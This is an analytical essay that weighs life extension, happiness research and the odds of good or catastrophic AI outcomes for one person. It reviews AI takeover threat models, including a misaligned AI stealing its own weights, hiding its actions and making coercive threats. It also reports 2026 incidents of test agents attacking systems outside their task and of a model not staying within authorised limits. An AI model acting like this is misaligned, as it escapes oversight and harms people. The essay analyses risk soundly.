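Health has not always improved in proportion to lifespan. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* reports that American life expectancy rose by 4.5 years for men and 2.4 for women between 1990 and 2016. About a quarter of the men's gain and a third of the women's were years in poor health. If the panel's 16 extra years followed the same pattern, and a year in poor health counted as half a year in full health, those 16 years would be worth 13 or 14 quality-adjusted years.

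The doctor Ezekiel Emanuel went further in a 2014 essay, arguing that physical and mental decline makes life after 75 a burden on the old and on those who love them. His argument applies to lives that medicine lengthens by keeping sick people alive. The animal experiments suggest that a treatment for aging itself would postpone the decline too, so 20 years gained that way should be worth more than 20 gained by treating one disease after another.

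Wave 10 used the Cantril ladder to measure quality of life. Interviewers ask people to picture a ladder on which step 10 is the best possible life for them and step 0 the worst, and to say which step they are on. The question measures how people judge their lives overall, which can differ from how they feel from day to day. Forecasters who expected the world average to stay flat noted that it had barely responded to the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic or recent inflation.

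The average answer could stay flat even if lives really improved, because everyone chooses what the top of the ladder stands for. Suppose the woman of 40 is on step 6 now, and her idea of the best possible life includes good health until 85. If the people around her begin to live in good health until 120, she will probably raise the top step to match. She could then have a much better life and still answer 6. Or she might get used to good health and feel no better than before, so that 6 would be accurate. We couldn't tell from the ladder which had happened. Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients how much time they would give up for better health. That question would work better because it compares the two lives directly.

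Wave 10 included a somewhat similar question about how much money American chatbot users would demand to give up AI for a month. The median expert put the average at about $450 in 2026 and $1,500 in 2030 under rapid progress. In earlier experiments, people wanted roughly $17,500 a year to go without search engines and $8,400 to go without email. Yet life satisfaction stayed nearly flat while those services spread. Part of the explanation may be that giving up email is hard when everyone else has it, so the amount people demand reflects the harm of being left out as well as the benefit of email itself. A few heavy users also pull the average up.

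Another limitation of using the ladder for the expected-welfare sum is that only living people answer the survey. If medicine gave everyone ten more years on step 5.5, the average would stay at 5.5 even though each person had gained ten years worth having. The phrase "without happiness" in the institute's title fairly summarizes the forecasts, but welfare over a lifetime could rise a lot even if the average ladder score stayed flat.

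### Money and happiness

The panel's pessimism about satisfaction has a precedent in economics. Easterlin (1974) found in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but Americans in general had not become happier as the country grew richer after the Second World War. One explanation is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, so a rise in everybody's income does not make them happier. Other economists dispute the finding because people in rich countries are considerably more satisfied than people in poor ones.

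Researchers later disagreed about whether more money stops helping above a certain income. Kahneman and Deaton reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness levelled off at around $75,000 a year, while Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers reanalysed the data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). For most people, happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income brought roughly the same improvement. The gains stopped only among the least happy fifth, at about $100,000. They suggested that beyond this point more money does little to relieve miseries such as heartbreak and bereavement.

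Higher incomes would make people happier, but only slightly. Typical happiness differed by around five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, a range of about four doublings. If rapid AI progress made advanced economies grow at 5% a year instead of 2% for thirty years, people would end up 2.4 times as rich as they would otherwise. If income caused the whole difference in happiness, this extra income would raise happiness by about a point and a half.

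Barrington-Leigh and Galbraith (2019) reached a compatible result when they projected life evaluations worldwide to 2050. Life evaluations rose little even in their optimistic material scenario, in which incomes grow by 4% a year and healthy life expectancy by 0.55 years a year. The projections varied far more with changes in non-material conditions, such as how much people can rely on each other. This is a reason for the woman of 40 to keep the quality weight after a success fairly close to 1, unless she expects AI to change more than her health and income. It might also affect her work and companionship, for better or worse.

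### Work and purpose

Some members of the panel expected AI to cause a "crisis in human purpose". Bostrom discusses this at length in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he assumes that the technical and political problems have been solved. He distinguishes the loss of paid work from a deeper redundancy, in which effort is no longer necessary for anything. People without jobs could still raise children, exercise and learn. But with sufficiently advanced technology, a machine might look after children better than their parents, and a pill might replace exercise or study.

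He answers that a good deal would remain. People could have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals, as players of games do. They could also have obligations that only they can meet, because a friend wants their company or a tradition requires a person to carry it on. A critic can object that a goal adopted for the sake of having a goal is a pretence. A fair reply is that mountaineers climb peaks a helicopter could reach, and few of them seem to find it meaningless. But other people still need things from mountaineers when they come home, and nobody has tested whether climbing would satisfy them without that.

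The closest evidence comes from people who already live without work. Unemployed people are generally much less satisfied with life than people with jobs, and lost income explains only part of the gap. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) studied Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their satisfaction rose when they retired, although their days and incomes hardly changed. They seem to have been hurt by failing to do what others expected of people their age. If that is right, people without jobs could be much more satisfied in a society where nobody needs to work than they are now. However, most retirees can look back on a working life, which people who grew up in such a society would not have.

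How well people live also depends on the company they have. The median expert in the panel's early surveys expected 30% of American adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2040, up from 6% in 2025. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. Those who chose to use it most were lonelier at the end and spent less time with other people. Because participants chose how much to use it, loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the other way round. Four weeks is also too short to show how a lifetime of AI companionship would affect people.

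*The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* argues that people cannot grasp whether life without aging would be better or worse than their own, so devoting resources to it is irrational. The same ignorance undermines the opposite view, held by Kass and the philosopher Hans Jonas, that mortality is a blessing. This ignorance also matters less if people can decide a little at a time. A healthy woman of 90 doesn't need to know what being 900 is like to judge whether she wants to be 91, as long as she remains free to stop.

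### Who would receive the gains

All of these figures are averages. Many forecasters thought that the extra years in America would go disproportionately to people with high incomes, while the optimists expected treatments for the main causes of death to reach everyone. An average of 95 could mean that the richer half of the population lives to 105 and the poorer half to 85, which is no longer than the poorer half would live under slow progress.

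The panel expected rapid AI to slow poor economies' catch-up with rich ones. The median expert forecast growth in 2050 of 5% in advanced economies and close to 6% in emerging and developing ones. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025, while the recent trend in advanced economies was about 2%. At those recent rates, the ratio of advanced to developing economies' total output would halve in about 30 years, but at the rates forecast for 2050 it would take over 70. Some members thought that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, closing the route by which workers in poor countries have moved into better jobs.

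Earlier groups of experts had similar worries. In a worldwide survey by the research centre Imagining the Digital Future (2024), more than half of the experts expected AI to have a more negative than positive effect on wealth inequality by 2040. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* lists faster science and higher productivity among its ten main benefits of AI, and worsening inequality and poverty among its ten main risks.

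Unequal gains are less fair, and they also add less to total happiness. If each doubling of income raises happiness by the same amount, an extra $2,000 a year does as much for someone who lives on $2,000 as an extra $200,000 does for someone who lives on $200,000. An economy that doubles in size could therefore improve many lives or hardly any, depending on who gets the new income.

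## What successful alignment changes, and what it leaves open

Better medicine and higher incomes would do the woman of 40 little good if she lost her life or her freedom to the AI that produced them. But alignment and a good outcome are different things. An aligned AI might serve only a handful of people, and a misaligned one might leave her alive and even comfortable. If a good outcome means a life from age 50 that is better than her baseline, its probability is

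P(good) = P(aligned) × P(good if aligned) + P(misaligned) × P(good if misaligned)

Suppose she thinks alignment has a 50% chance of succeeding. She gives an aligned AI a 70% chance of turning out well for her, and a misaligned one 10%. Her chance of a good outcome is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40%, which matches the chance of success in her earlier table. The table below compares her invented numbers with equally invented ones for an optimist and a pessimist. Each figure in brackets shows how many percentage points the chance of a good outcome would rise if that input alone rose by ten points.

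| Whose inputs | P(aligned) | P(good if aligned) | P(good if misaligned) | P(good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman of 40 | 50% (+6) | 70% (+5) | 10% (+5) | 40% |
| Optimist | 90% (+5) | 80% (+9) | 30% (+1) | 75% |
| Pessimist | 10% (+5.5) | 60% (+1) | 5% (+9) | 10.5% |

The optimist should worry mostly about what people will do with aligned AI, because futures in which alignment succeeds account for 18 percentage points of the 25% chance that things go badly. The pessimist thinks misalignment is almost certain, so how people would fare under a misaligned AI matters most. But for someone who is sure that misalignment kills everyone, the chance of faring well under it is fixed at zero, and only alignment can help.

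Real estimates are even further apart than these. The essay *against if anyone builds it everyone dies* puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Yudkowsky once told the columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

### The case that misalignment kills everyone

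Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, as Kraus describes it in a review of their book, starts with how companies make AI. Engineers set up billions of numbers, called weights, and let a training process adjust them until the language model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can look at the weights and tell what the model will do in a new situation. Training for success also tends to produce systems that behave as if they wanted things. For example, the chess program Stockfish protects its queen because that helps it win. Companies are now training AI to pursue longer and more open-ended tasks.

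Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce goals that differ from the ones developers intended, much as evolution selected people for survival and reproduction but left them craving ice cream. If a superintelligence with such unintended goals came into conflict with humanity, they think humanity would be as outmatched as a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The machine could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use science that nobody else had discovered.

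In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI that was completely indifferent to people would destroy them. It could burn living things for energy, and if it enclosed the sun to collect the light, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and killing them would be easier than guarding against that forever. When someone objects that humans haven't killed all the cows, Soares points to horses. Their numbers collapsed after the invention of the car, and the ones that remain are there because some people like them.

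This last part of the argument is strong, and even people who reject the conclusion accept it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls extinction unlikely but agrees that everyone would die if AIs had effectively all the power and no internal or external motive to keep people alive.

The earlier steps are less secure. Kraus points out that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas developers can stop training, test the model and change it. A superhuman AI would also have to steal its own weights, get access to laboratories and hide its actions, and people can make each of these harder. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people will have tested their precautions only on AIs too weak to kill everyone. They compare trusting such precautions with a stronger system to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its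 tests on Earth.

That reply requires a sharp break between the last AI that people can study safely and the first one they can't stop. If capabilities grow more smoothly, developers can use each generation to help test the next. Kraus finds no clear explanation of why Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a break. The break may still happen, but without a good argument that it will, a figure like 99.5% is far too high.

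### Why a misaligned AI might spare people

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a reply to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing everyone would gain a superintelligence almost nothing. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI's expansion by about a month, and that killing humans would add between a billionth and a trillionth to its resources. A trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend more than that on many odd causes. So even a slight preference for human survival could be enough for the AI to spare us. Christiano thought a takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions.

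Another hope is that AI would find people useful enough to trade with. Skeptics often object that humans don't trade with ants, but Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks the comparison is broadly wrong. Ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning, for a price that people would happily pay, but nobody can tell an ant what to do, whereas AI will be able to talk to people. Soares answers that a sufficiently capable AI could take a person apart and build a better trading partner from the atoms. Trade might therefore protect people from fairly weak AIs, but it is a poor defence against a superintelligence.

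In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive at the time would die. He puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. In his view, the largest single danger is industrial growth so fast that it boils the oceans or strips the land. He thinks there is a 25% chance that this kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

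If industry doesn't wipe people out, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of them, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Weaker AIs are more dangerous here because they may be unable to secure their victory without mass killing. Greenblatt adds another four percentage points of extinction risk for AIs that want people dead or want to alter them so drastically that it amounts to death.

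Most of this relative optimism comes from Greenblatt's guess that a misaligned AI would probably keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks it is about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to do so, and about 80% likely that a small motive would be enough, which together give a probability of roughly 70%. A small motive might not be enough if the AI was in a hurry, if several AIs were racing each other, or if saving humanity was such a low priority that none of them acted on it.

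One reader of the notes followed the same reasoning but put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader argued that developers who managed to make an AI care about actual people would probably also have prevented the takeover. With 15% in place of 85%, the product falls from about 70% to 12%, and industrial growth would then kill most people in nearly nine cases out of ten. Most of the reader's remaining hope was that aliens might pay the AI to keep humans around.

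Christiano expects AIs to care somewhat about humans because preferences form messily, and there are many ways to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created you. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares grant this for the sake of argument and still expect a bad result. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Or it might edit people to suit its other tastes, just as humans who love nature might still remove the parasites. They think very few ways of caring about humans would turn out well for humans.

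They are right that an AI caring a little about humans doesn't guarantee them a good life. But their examples are much stronger evidence that survivors might live strangely or badly than that everyone would die, and Soares told Christiano that he was not arguing with high confidence against humanity getting some small future. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as survival, since Soares would count an altered copy of humanity as dead. No experiment has tested what a superintelligence would care about. Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort and very speculative, so his 50% is best read as meaning that he isn't certain either way.

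If the woman of 40 had a 50% chance of surviving a takeover, her chance of a good outcome could still be lower. Her baseline is 30 quality-adjusted years, so survivors would need to average 60 for the takeover to match it in expectation. An AI with only a slight interest in people might keep survivors in a shelter on a ruined planet. If one survivor in five got a life better than the baseline, P(good if misaligned) would be 10%, the figure in her row of the table.

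### An obedient AI and the people it obeys

Successful alignment would mean that AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. If an aligned AI does what its user wants, it would be more useful than an unreliable one to a person who wants to start an epidemic. Developers can instead build systems that refuse such requests, but the developers then decide what everyone else may do with the technology, which can add to the power of whoever runs the system.

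For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. The researchers most often raised concerns about concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems that are best at coding and research for their own use. A company might earn more by using its computers to develop the next model than by selling access to the current one, and withholding the current model would also avoid helping competitors.

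The researchers also gave reasons to expect the opposite. Companies need revenue to satisfy investors, so holding back their best product is expensive. Some thought the American government would step in, which might only move the power from a company to a state. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited accepted, so the interviews are better as a source of arguments than as a measure of opinion in the field.

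AI could make concentrated power unusually hard to undo. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and any of them can refuse an order or join a revolt. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that automated security forces would remove this check. Alignment makes the problem worse if the AI is aligned with the dictator, since perfectly reliable AI soldiers would never refuse an order. Whether the woman of 40 benefits from aligned AI could then depend on how kind its owners are and whether she lives somewhere they care about.

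### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could also lose control without anyone trying to seize it. In their account, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Businesses have to make what people want in order to attract customers, and most people can be customers only because someone pays them to work.

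If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly every job, companies and governments depend less on people. A company that insists on human managers loses to one that doesn't. Families and employers stop paying for training in skills that machines will soon have, which makes people even less useful. Governments collect most of their taxes from AI profits and have less reason to keep citizens educated, healthy or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, where rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else.

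One obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI and share out the money, but "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that this could backfire. Citizens who once funded the government would depend on its payments, so it would have power over them instead of the other way round. Culture is no safer as a defence, because companies made rich by AI could spend their money on shaping opinion as well as on lobbying. The paper considers aligning individual systems insufficient because all this may happen even when every AI does exactly what its user asked. It also admits that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of human influence.

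Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, describes a similar loss of power but attributes it to a different cause. She expects AI agents with their own aims to outcompete people at work, in investment and in politics, perhaps "in a trillion small familiar ways" rather than in one crushing step. On her account, people could lose their jobs and still be safe if the AI cared about them in the right way. Kulveit and colleagues think competition between companies and states would displace people even then. Someone who expects alignment to succeed can therefore accept most of Grace's argument without alarm, but needs a separate answer to Kulveit and colleagues.

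The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would see a gradual loss of influence as it happened, understand it better than they can now, and have powerful AI to help them respond. A sudden takeover, by contrast, may be too late to stop by the time it becomes visible. The essay also questions whether handing decisions to AI always means losing control. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI that is better at getting them what they want could increase their real control over events. Refusing to hand over some decisions could then be a grave mistake.

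The second point seems right for an AI that works for the public, but worrying for one that works for its owner. The point about time is good as long as people still have leverage when they notice the problem. Workers can strike while employers need them, but a strike by people who no longer do any of the work would accomplish little. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to measure the loss of leverage early, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major company decisions AI makes.

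Institutions may also keep serving people whose work is no longer needed. Retired people keep their pensions and votes after employers stop needing them. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, although it was already one when it found the oil. These cases offer limited encouragement, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country that needs no human work, which has never existed.

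Their scenario also requires AI to keep improving while society breaks down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption of uninterrupted progress as common to such accounts. Mass unemployment, a political revolt or a war between states could easily interrupt the investment that AI depends on. That would slow the loss of influence, but few people would want it to happen this way.

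How much this lowers P(good if aligned) depends on whether people become poor or only lose power. If the economy grew a thousandfold and the human share of it fell to 1%, people would be ten times as rich as they are now but control almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and they regard it as an enormous loss for humanity even if living standards never fall. The woman of 40 might be quite happy with it. The greater danger to her own welfare is absolute disempowerment, in which competition from AI raises the price of land and energy until people can't afford to live. Because the process is gradual, she might die of old age before it gets that far, so a child born today has more to fear from it.

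### What the events of 2026 suggest about alignment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into another company's systems, which nobody had asked them to do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. This fits the claim that training for success produces behaviour that developers don't want. The incident should lower P(aligned), by an amount that depends on how surprising it would be if alignment were eventually going to succeed.

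An incident like this wouldn't be very surprising, because early versions of most technologies fail. Suppose it is one and a half times as likely if alignment of superintelligence fails as if it succeeds. Someone who began with a 50% estimate that alignment would succeed should then lower it to 40%. With the woman's other inputs unchanged, her estimated chance of a good outcome falls from 40% to 34%. If the incident was equally likely either way, she shouldn't change her estimate. The agents were far from superintelligent, so a very large change would be hard to justify.

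Comparing models might be more informative than looking at a single incident. The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that OpenAI's newest model completed attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If stronger models are also more inclined to overstep, that is evidence against the hope that alignment will improve along with capability. However, the testers counted completed attacks, so Astra may have succeeded where the older model would have tried and failed. They had also switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour.

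OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The test result is a reason to lower P(aligned), since one of the richest developers could not get a current model to follow its instructions reliably. The decision to hold the model back is a reason to raise it a little, since the company looked for the problem, found it and accepted a commercial cost. But a test can catch only misbehaviour that the model shows during the test, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about systems clever enough to hide it.

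Developers' ratings of their own models can affect a different part of the formula. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating describes how much damage the model could do, but a dangerous model can still be perfectly obedient. It therefore gives the woman of 40 more reason to fear misuse, and to doubt that people could contain a misaligned system, than to revise her estimate of how likely misalignment is.

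Having AI do the alignment research may be the best hope for a higher P(aligned), and Kraus calls it perhaps the most important reason for optimism. He finds it hard to rule out that near-future AI systems will be capable enough to produce useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. They have a point about checking, because researchers can't see whether a method for aligning superintelligence works until there is a superintelligence to try it on.

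Early results suggest that research judgement is harder to automate than engineering. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This is only two cases, and newer models may do better. Still, if AI speeds up engineering before it can judge research, it will help people build stronger systems sooner than it helps them work out whether those systems are safe. Twenty of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Automation should raise the woman's estimate only to the extent that developers use it for alignment, and can check the answers, before they use it to build something they can't control.

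## Outcomes worse than death

P(good) doesn't distinguish death from a life of misery, because neither is a good outcome. In the expected-welfare sum, death adds nothing, but a life below the zero point subtracts more the longer it lasts. An unlikely future in which people live very badly for a very long time can therefore cancel out a much more likely good one.

The woman of 40 gave bad survival a weight of 0.5, so those years were still worth having. If she moves one percentage point of the 20% chance of bad survival to a future worse than death, the remaining 19 points contribute 1.9 quality-adjusted years, and success still contributes 24. The table shows how her total depends on what that future is like. A weight of −1 means that a year is as bad as an ordinary year is good.

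| Years after a success | Years in the future worse than death | Weight of those years | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | −1 | 25.7 |
| 50 | 1,400 | −1 | 11.9 |
| 50 | 1,400 | −2 | −2.1 |
| 1,400 | 1,400 | −2 | 645.9 |

In the third row, a 1% chance of misery outweighs a 40% chance of success, mainly because the misery lasts 28 times as long. In the last row, success also brings 1,400 years of life, and the same misery subtracts only 28 from a total of about 674. The last row seems the fairer comparison, because medicine that could keep miserable people alive for 1,400 years could presumably do the same for happy ones. Someone who still fears the 1% chance has to think that the bad life would be far more intense than the good one, or that a good outcome is very unlikely.

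### When misery cancels a good outcome

Let the good outcome have probability p_g and last T_g years, each with a quality weight of q. The future worse than death has probability p_b and lasts T_b years, each with a weight of −s. Leaving out milder kinds of bad survival, the sum is

expected welfare = p_g × T_g × q − p_b × T_b × s

The two terms cancel when

s/q = (p_g / p_b) × (T_g / T_b)

If both lives are equally long, the last ratio is 1 and only the probabilities matter. For example, when a good outcome is three times as likely as misery, the sum is negative if a bad year is more than three times as bad as a good year is good.

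The probability of death does not appear in this condition, so it can't settle whether expected welfare is positive or negative. People often overlook this when they dismiss futures worse than death on the ground that extinction is far more likely. Someone who gives death a 98% probability, and a good life and misery 1% each, has the same threshold as someone who rules out death and gives the other two 50% each.

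Bostrom's go/no-go formula needs a similar addition, because he assumes that life after a successful launch has a positive weight. Let x be the chance that everyone dies and y the chance of 1,400 years at a weight of −s. With a weight of 1 for good years, launching beats never launching if

(1 − x − y) × 1,400 − y × 1,400 × s > 40

which simplifies to x + (1 + s) × y < 97.1%. Each percentage point of misery therefore counts as much as 1 + s points of death. If a bad year is ten times as bad as a good one is good, a 5% chance of misery lowers the tolerable risk of death from 97% to 42%. A 9% chance makes launching worse than never launching even if the AI kills nobody.

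### Gooen's model for a selfish person

In *Critique my model*, Ozzie Gooen uses Guesstimate, an estimation tool he created, to estimate what AGI would be worth to someone who cares only about their own future happiness. He counts the quality-adjusted years such a person could expect in futures where a single AGI takes control, without subtracting the life they would have had without AGI. His 90% interval runs from about −300 to 1,600 quality-adjusted years, with an average of 420. He later added that readers' comments had made the model somewhat outdated.

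In reply to a commenter, Gooen gave the rough probabilities behind the result. A given person has about a 99.7% chance of dying, a 0.25% chance of living indefinitely in a good way and a 0.16% chance of doing so in a bad way. (The rounded figures add up to slightly more than 100%.) The good outcome is so unlikely partly because the AGI has to preserve humans, the person has to live long enough to see it, and whoever controls the AGI has to choose to sustain that person.

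If the good and bad lives are equally long, the sum turns negative once a bad year is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a good year is good (0.25 divided by 0.16). The commenter had read the odds as 2.5 to 1.3, which would put the threshold at 1.9. Gooen believed that bad outcomes were both much less likely and much less intense than good ones. But 0.16% isn't much less than 0.25%, so his positive average depends heavily on the assumption about intensity.

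The size of the result depends even more on how much a person cares about the distant future. Gooen used hyperbolic discounting, in which a year counts for less the further away it is, but the decline slows with time. At a rate of 1%, a billion good years would count as about 1,600. A commenter objected that most people don't endorse caring less about a year merely because it comes later. Gooen then allowed a 1% chance that a rational selfish person would discount at a rate of 10⁻¹³ or less, which raised the average from 420 to 100 million quality-adjusted years.

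He still saw a case for some discounting, because people change and may care less about a distant future self who hardly resembles them. Another commenter replied that a superintelligence could probably stop those changes. Either way, discounting shrinks the value of a long good life and an equally long bad one by the same proportion, so it can make an enormous total modest but can't make a negative total positive.

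### Why an AI would keep miserable people alive

One commenter on *Critique my model* thought that Gooen was too hopeful about the survivors. The commenter expected that most environments that keep humans alive, but that nobody has designed for their wellbeing, would make people quite unhappy. Gooen agreed, but he doubted that an AI would pick such an environment at random. He couldn't see what use it would have for humans in the long run, except to let them enjoy themselves or to bargain with them around the time AGI arrives. He compared this to how people treat animals, and expected that once we have better sources of food, we will either kill all the animals or keep some in zoos and reserves.

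*But why would the AI kill us?* supports him. If an AI that is indifferent to people would destroy them, indifference leads to death, which contributes zero to expected welfare, rather than to long misery. But the animal comparison shows how long the "short run" can last, since people have farmed animals for thousands of years without finding a full substitute for meat. An AI would probably find a substitute for human labour much sooner. Gooen's exception for bargaining is more troubling, because a hostage is useful only while alive and the captor has little reason to make the hostage comfortable.

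The commenter's argument also has a gap, because a quite unhappy life can still be better than death. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* gives the example of a misaligned AGI that keeps humans as "pets", limiting their growth without making them suffer immensely. Many people kept this way would probably still want to live.

This disagreement is enough to change the answer in Gooen's model. Moving 0.05 percentage points from the good outcome to the bad one leaves the good outcome at 0.20% and the bad one at 0.21%. The threshold then falls from 1.6 to 0.95, so the sum would be negative even if a bad year were only as bad as a good year is good.

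### How such futures could come about

Much of the research on terrible futures concerns s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a very large scale. Most of the potential victims are animals or digital minds that don't exist yet, so the probability of an s-risk differs from the probability that the woman of 40 will suffer. And a cruel government could make her life worse than death without causing suffering on that scale.

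DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that someone intends, suffering that is a side effect of other goals, and suffering in nature. The last kind mostly concerns wild creatures on other planets, so it hardly affects her prospects.

A cruel ruler is the danger with the clearest historical precedent. Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur in the same people, so those who enjoy causing suffering may also be unusually manipulative and keen on power. But a fanatic could do as much harm as a sadist. Many people believe that those who break fundamental moral rules deserve to suffer, even when the suffering doesn't deter or reform anyone, and DiGiovanni expects this belief to last. Past tyrants eventually died or lost power, but automated soldiers and a treatment for aging might let a future one rule indefinitely.

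Even so, most people who lived under past tyrannies presumably wanted to go on living, and the worst treatment usually fell on a minority. If the woman of 40 thought such a regime had a 2% chance of arising, and that she would then have a 5% chance of being in that minority, her risk of the worst treatment would be 0.1%. The 2% and 5% are invented, but the result is close to Gooen's figure.

Conflict between AI systems could also put people in danger. An AI that cared nothing about humans might threaten to torture them to extract concessions from a rival that did. If the bargaining failed, it might carry out the threat, even though both sides would have been better off with a deal. Most human wars are also worse for both sides than a deal would be, but they can still break out when each side misjudges the other or can't trust its promises. DiGiovanni argues that these causes would apply to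 superhuman AIs too.

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt also mentions threats, including one system paying another to carry them out. He thinks carrying them out would probably leave people worse off than dead, but finds it unclear why anyone would target such a powerless group. A threat to harm humans would work only against a system that cared about them. That system would have good reason to protect them, and threatening it would be pointless if it had a firm policy of never giving in.

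An AI could also come to pursue suffering because its training almost succeeded. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with an arbitrary wrong goal would not specifically aim to cause it. But if developers train an AI to prevent suffering, its goal does involve suffering, and an error could make it seek what they wanted it to avoid. DiGiovanni cites a low-stakes case at OpenAI, in which researchers tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it maximise such text instead. Developers would easily notice such a complete reversal in a weak model, but they might miss a subtler error, such as a mistaken concept of happiness.

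Finally, an AI might cause suffering because it found people useful and didn't care how they felt. Slaveholders mostly wanted labour, and tolerated the suffering it caused because they gave their victims little moral consideration. A superintelligence would have little need for human workers, so this danger is greater for digital minds than for living people. For living people, experiments are a more plausible threat than forced labour, since an AI might study humans to learn how they react.

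Successful alignment would make an uncontrolled AI less likely, but it would also give a malevolent ruler a tool that works. Partial progress might make a near miss more likely. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks, and considers research on cooperation between AI systems arguably more robust. For the woman of 40, a higher P(aligned) could raise the chances of both the best and the worst outcomes.

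### How likely they are

Published probabilities are scarce. DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem "much less likely" than human extinction but gives no figure. One reason to expect these risks to be rare is that nobody has direct evidence of them. Another is that most intelligent agents want things other than suffering.

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about an 8% chance that many people die because the AIs actively want to kill or alter them. His definition of death includes changing people without their consent in ways they would consider as bad as death or worse, so the 8% combines ordinary killing with some fates worse than death. He says other outcomes worse than death are possible but doesn't estimate their probability. Gooen does estimate one person's chance of indefinite misery, at 0.16%, but he made up many of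 his inputs.

These figures justify treating long misery as unlikely, but whether the sum is positive also depends on how likely a good outcome is. If the woman of 40 combined her own 40% chance of success with Gooen's 0.16% chance of misery, success would be 250 times as likely as misery. With equally long lives, a bad year would have to be more than 250 times as bad as a good year is good to make her sum negative. For Gooen's selfish person, it would have to be only 1.6 times as bad. A small chance of misery is therefore most likely to make the sum negative for people who already consider a good outcome very unlikely.

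### Whether suffering can be more intense than happiness

One way to compare a terrible year with a good one is to ask how many extra good years would persuade someone to live through it. Many people might accept a year of confinement and boredom in exchange for two or three good years. Ten would probably not be enough for a year of continuous torture, and some people would refuse any number. Given Gooen's probabilities, expected welfare would be negative if the bad life resembled torture, but might be positive if it resembled life in a zoo.

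Evolution may explain the difference. A fatal injury ends every chance to reproduce, whereas one more meal or mate improves those chances only a little. Natural selection may therefore have favoured animals whose worst pains were stronger than their greatest pleasures. If so, suffering can be more intense than happiness in the brains people now have.

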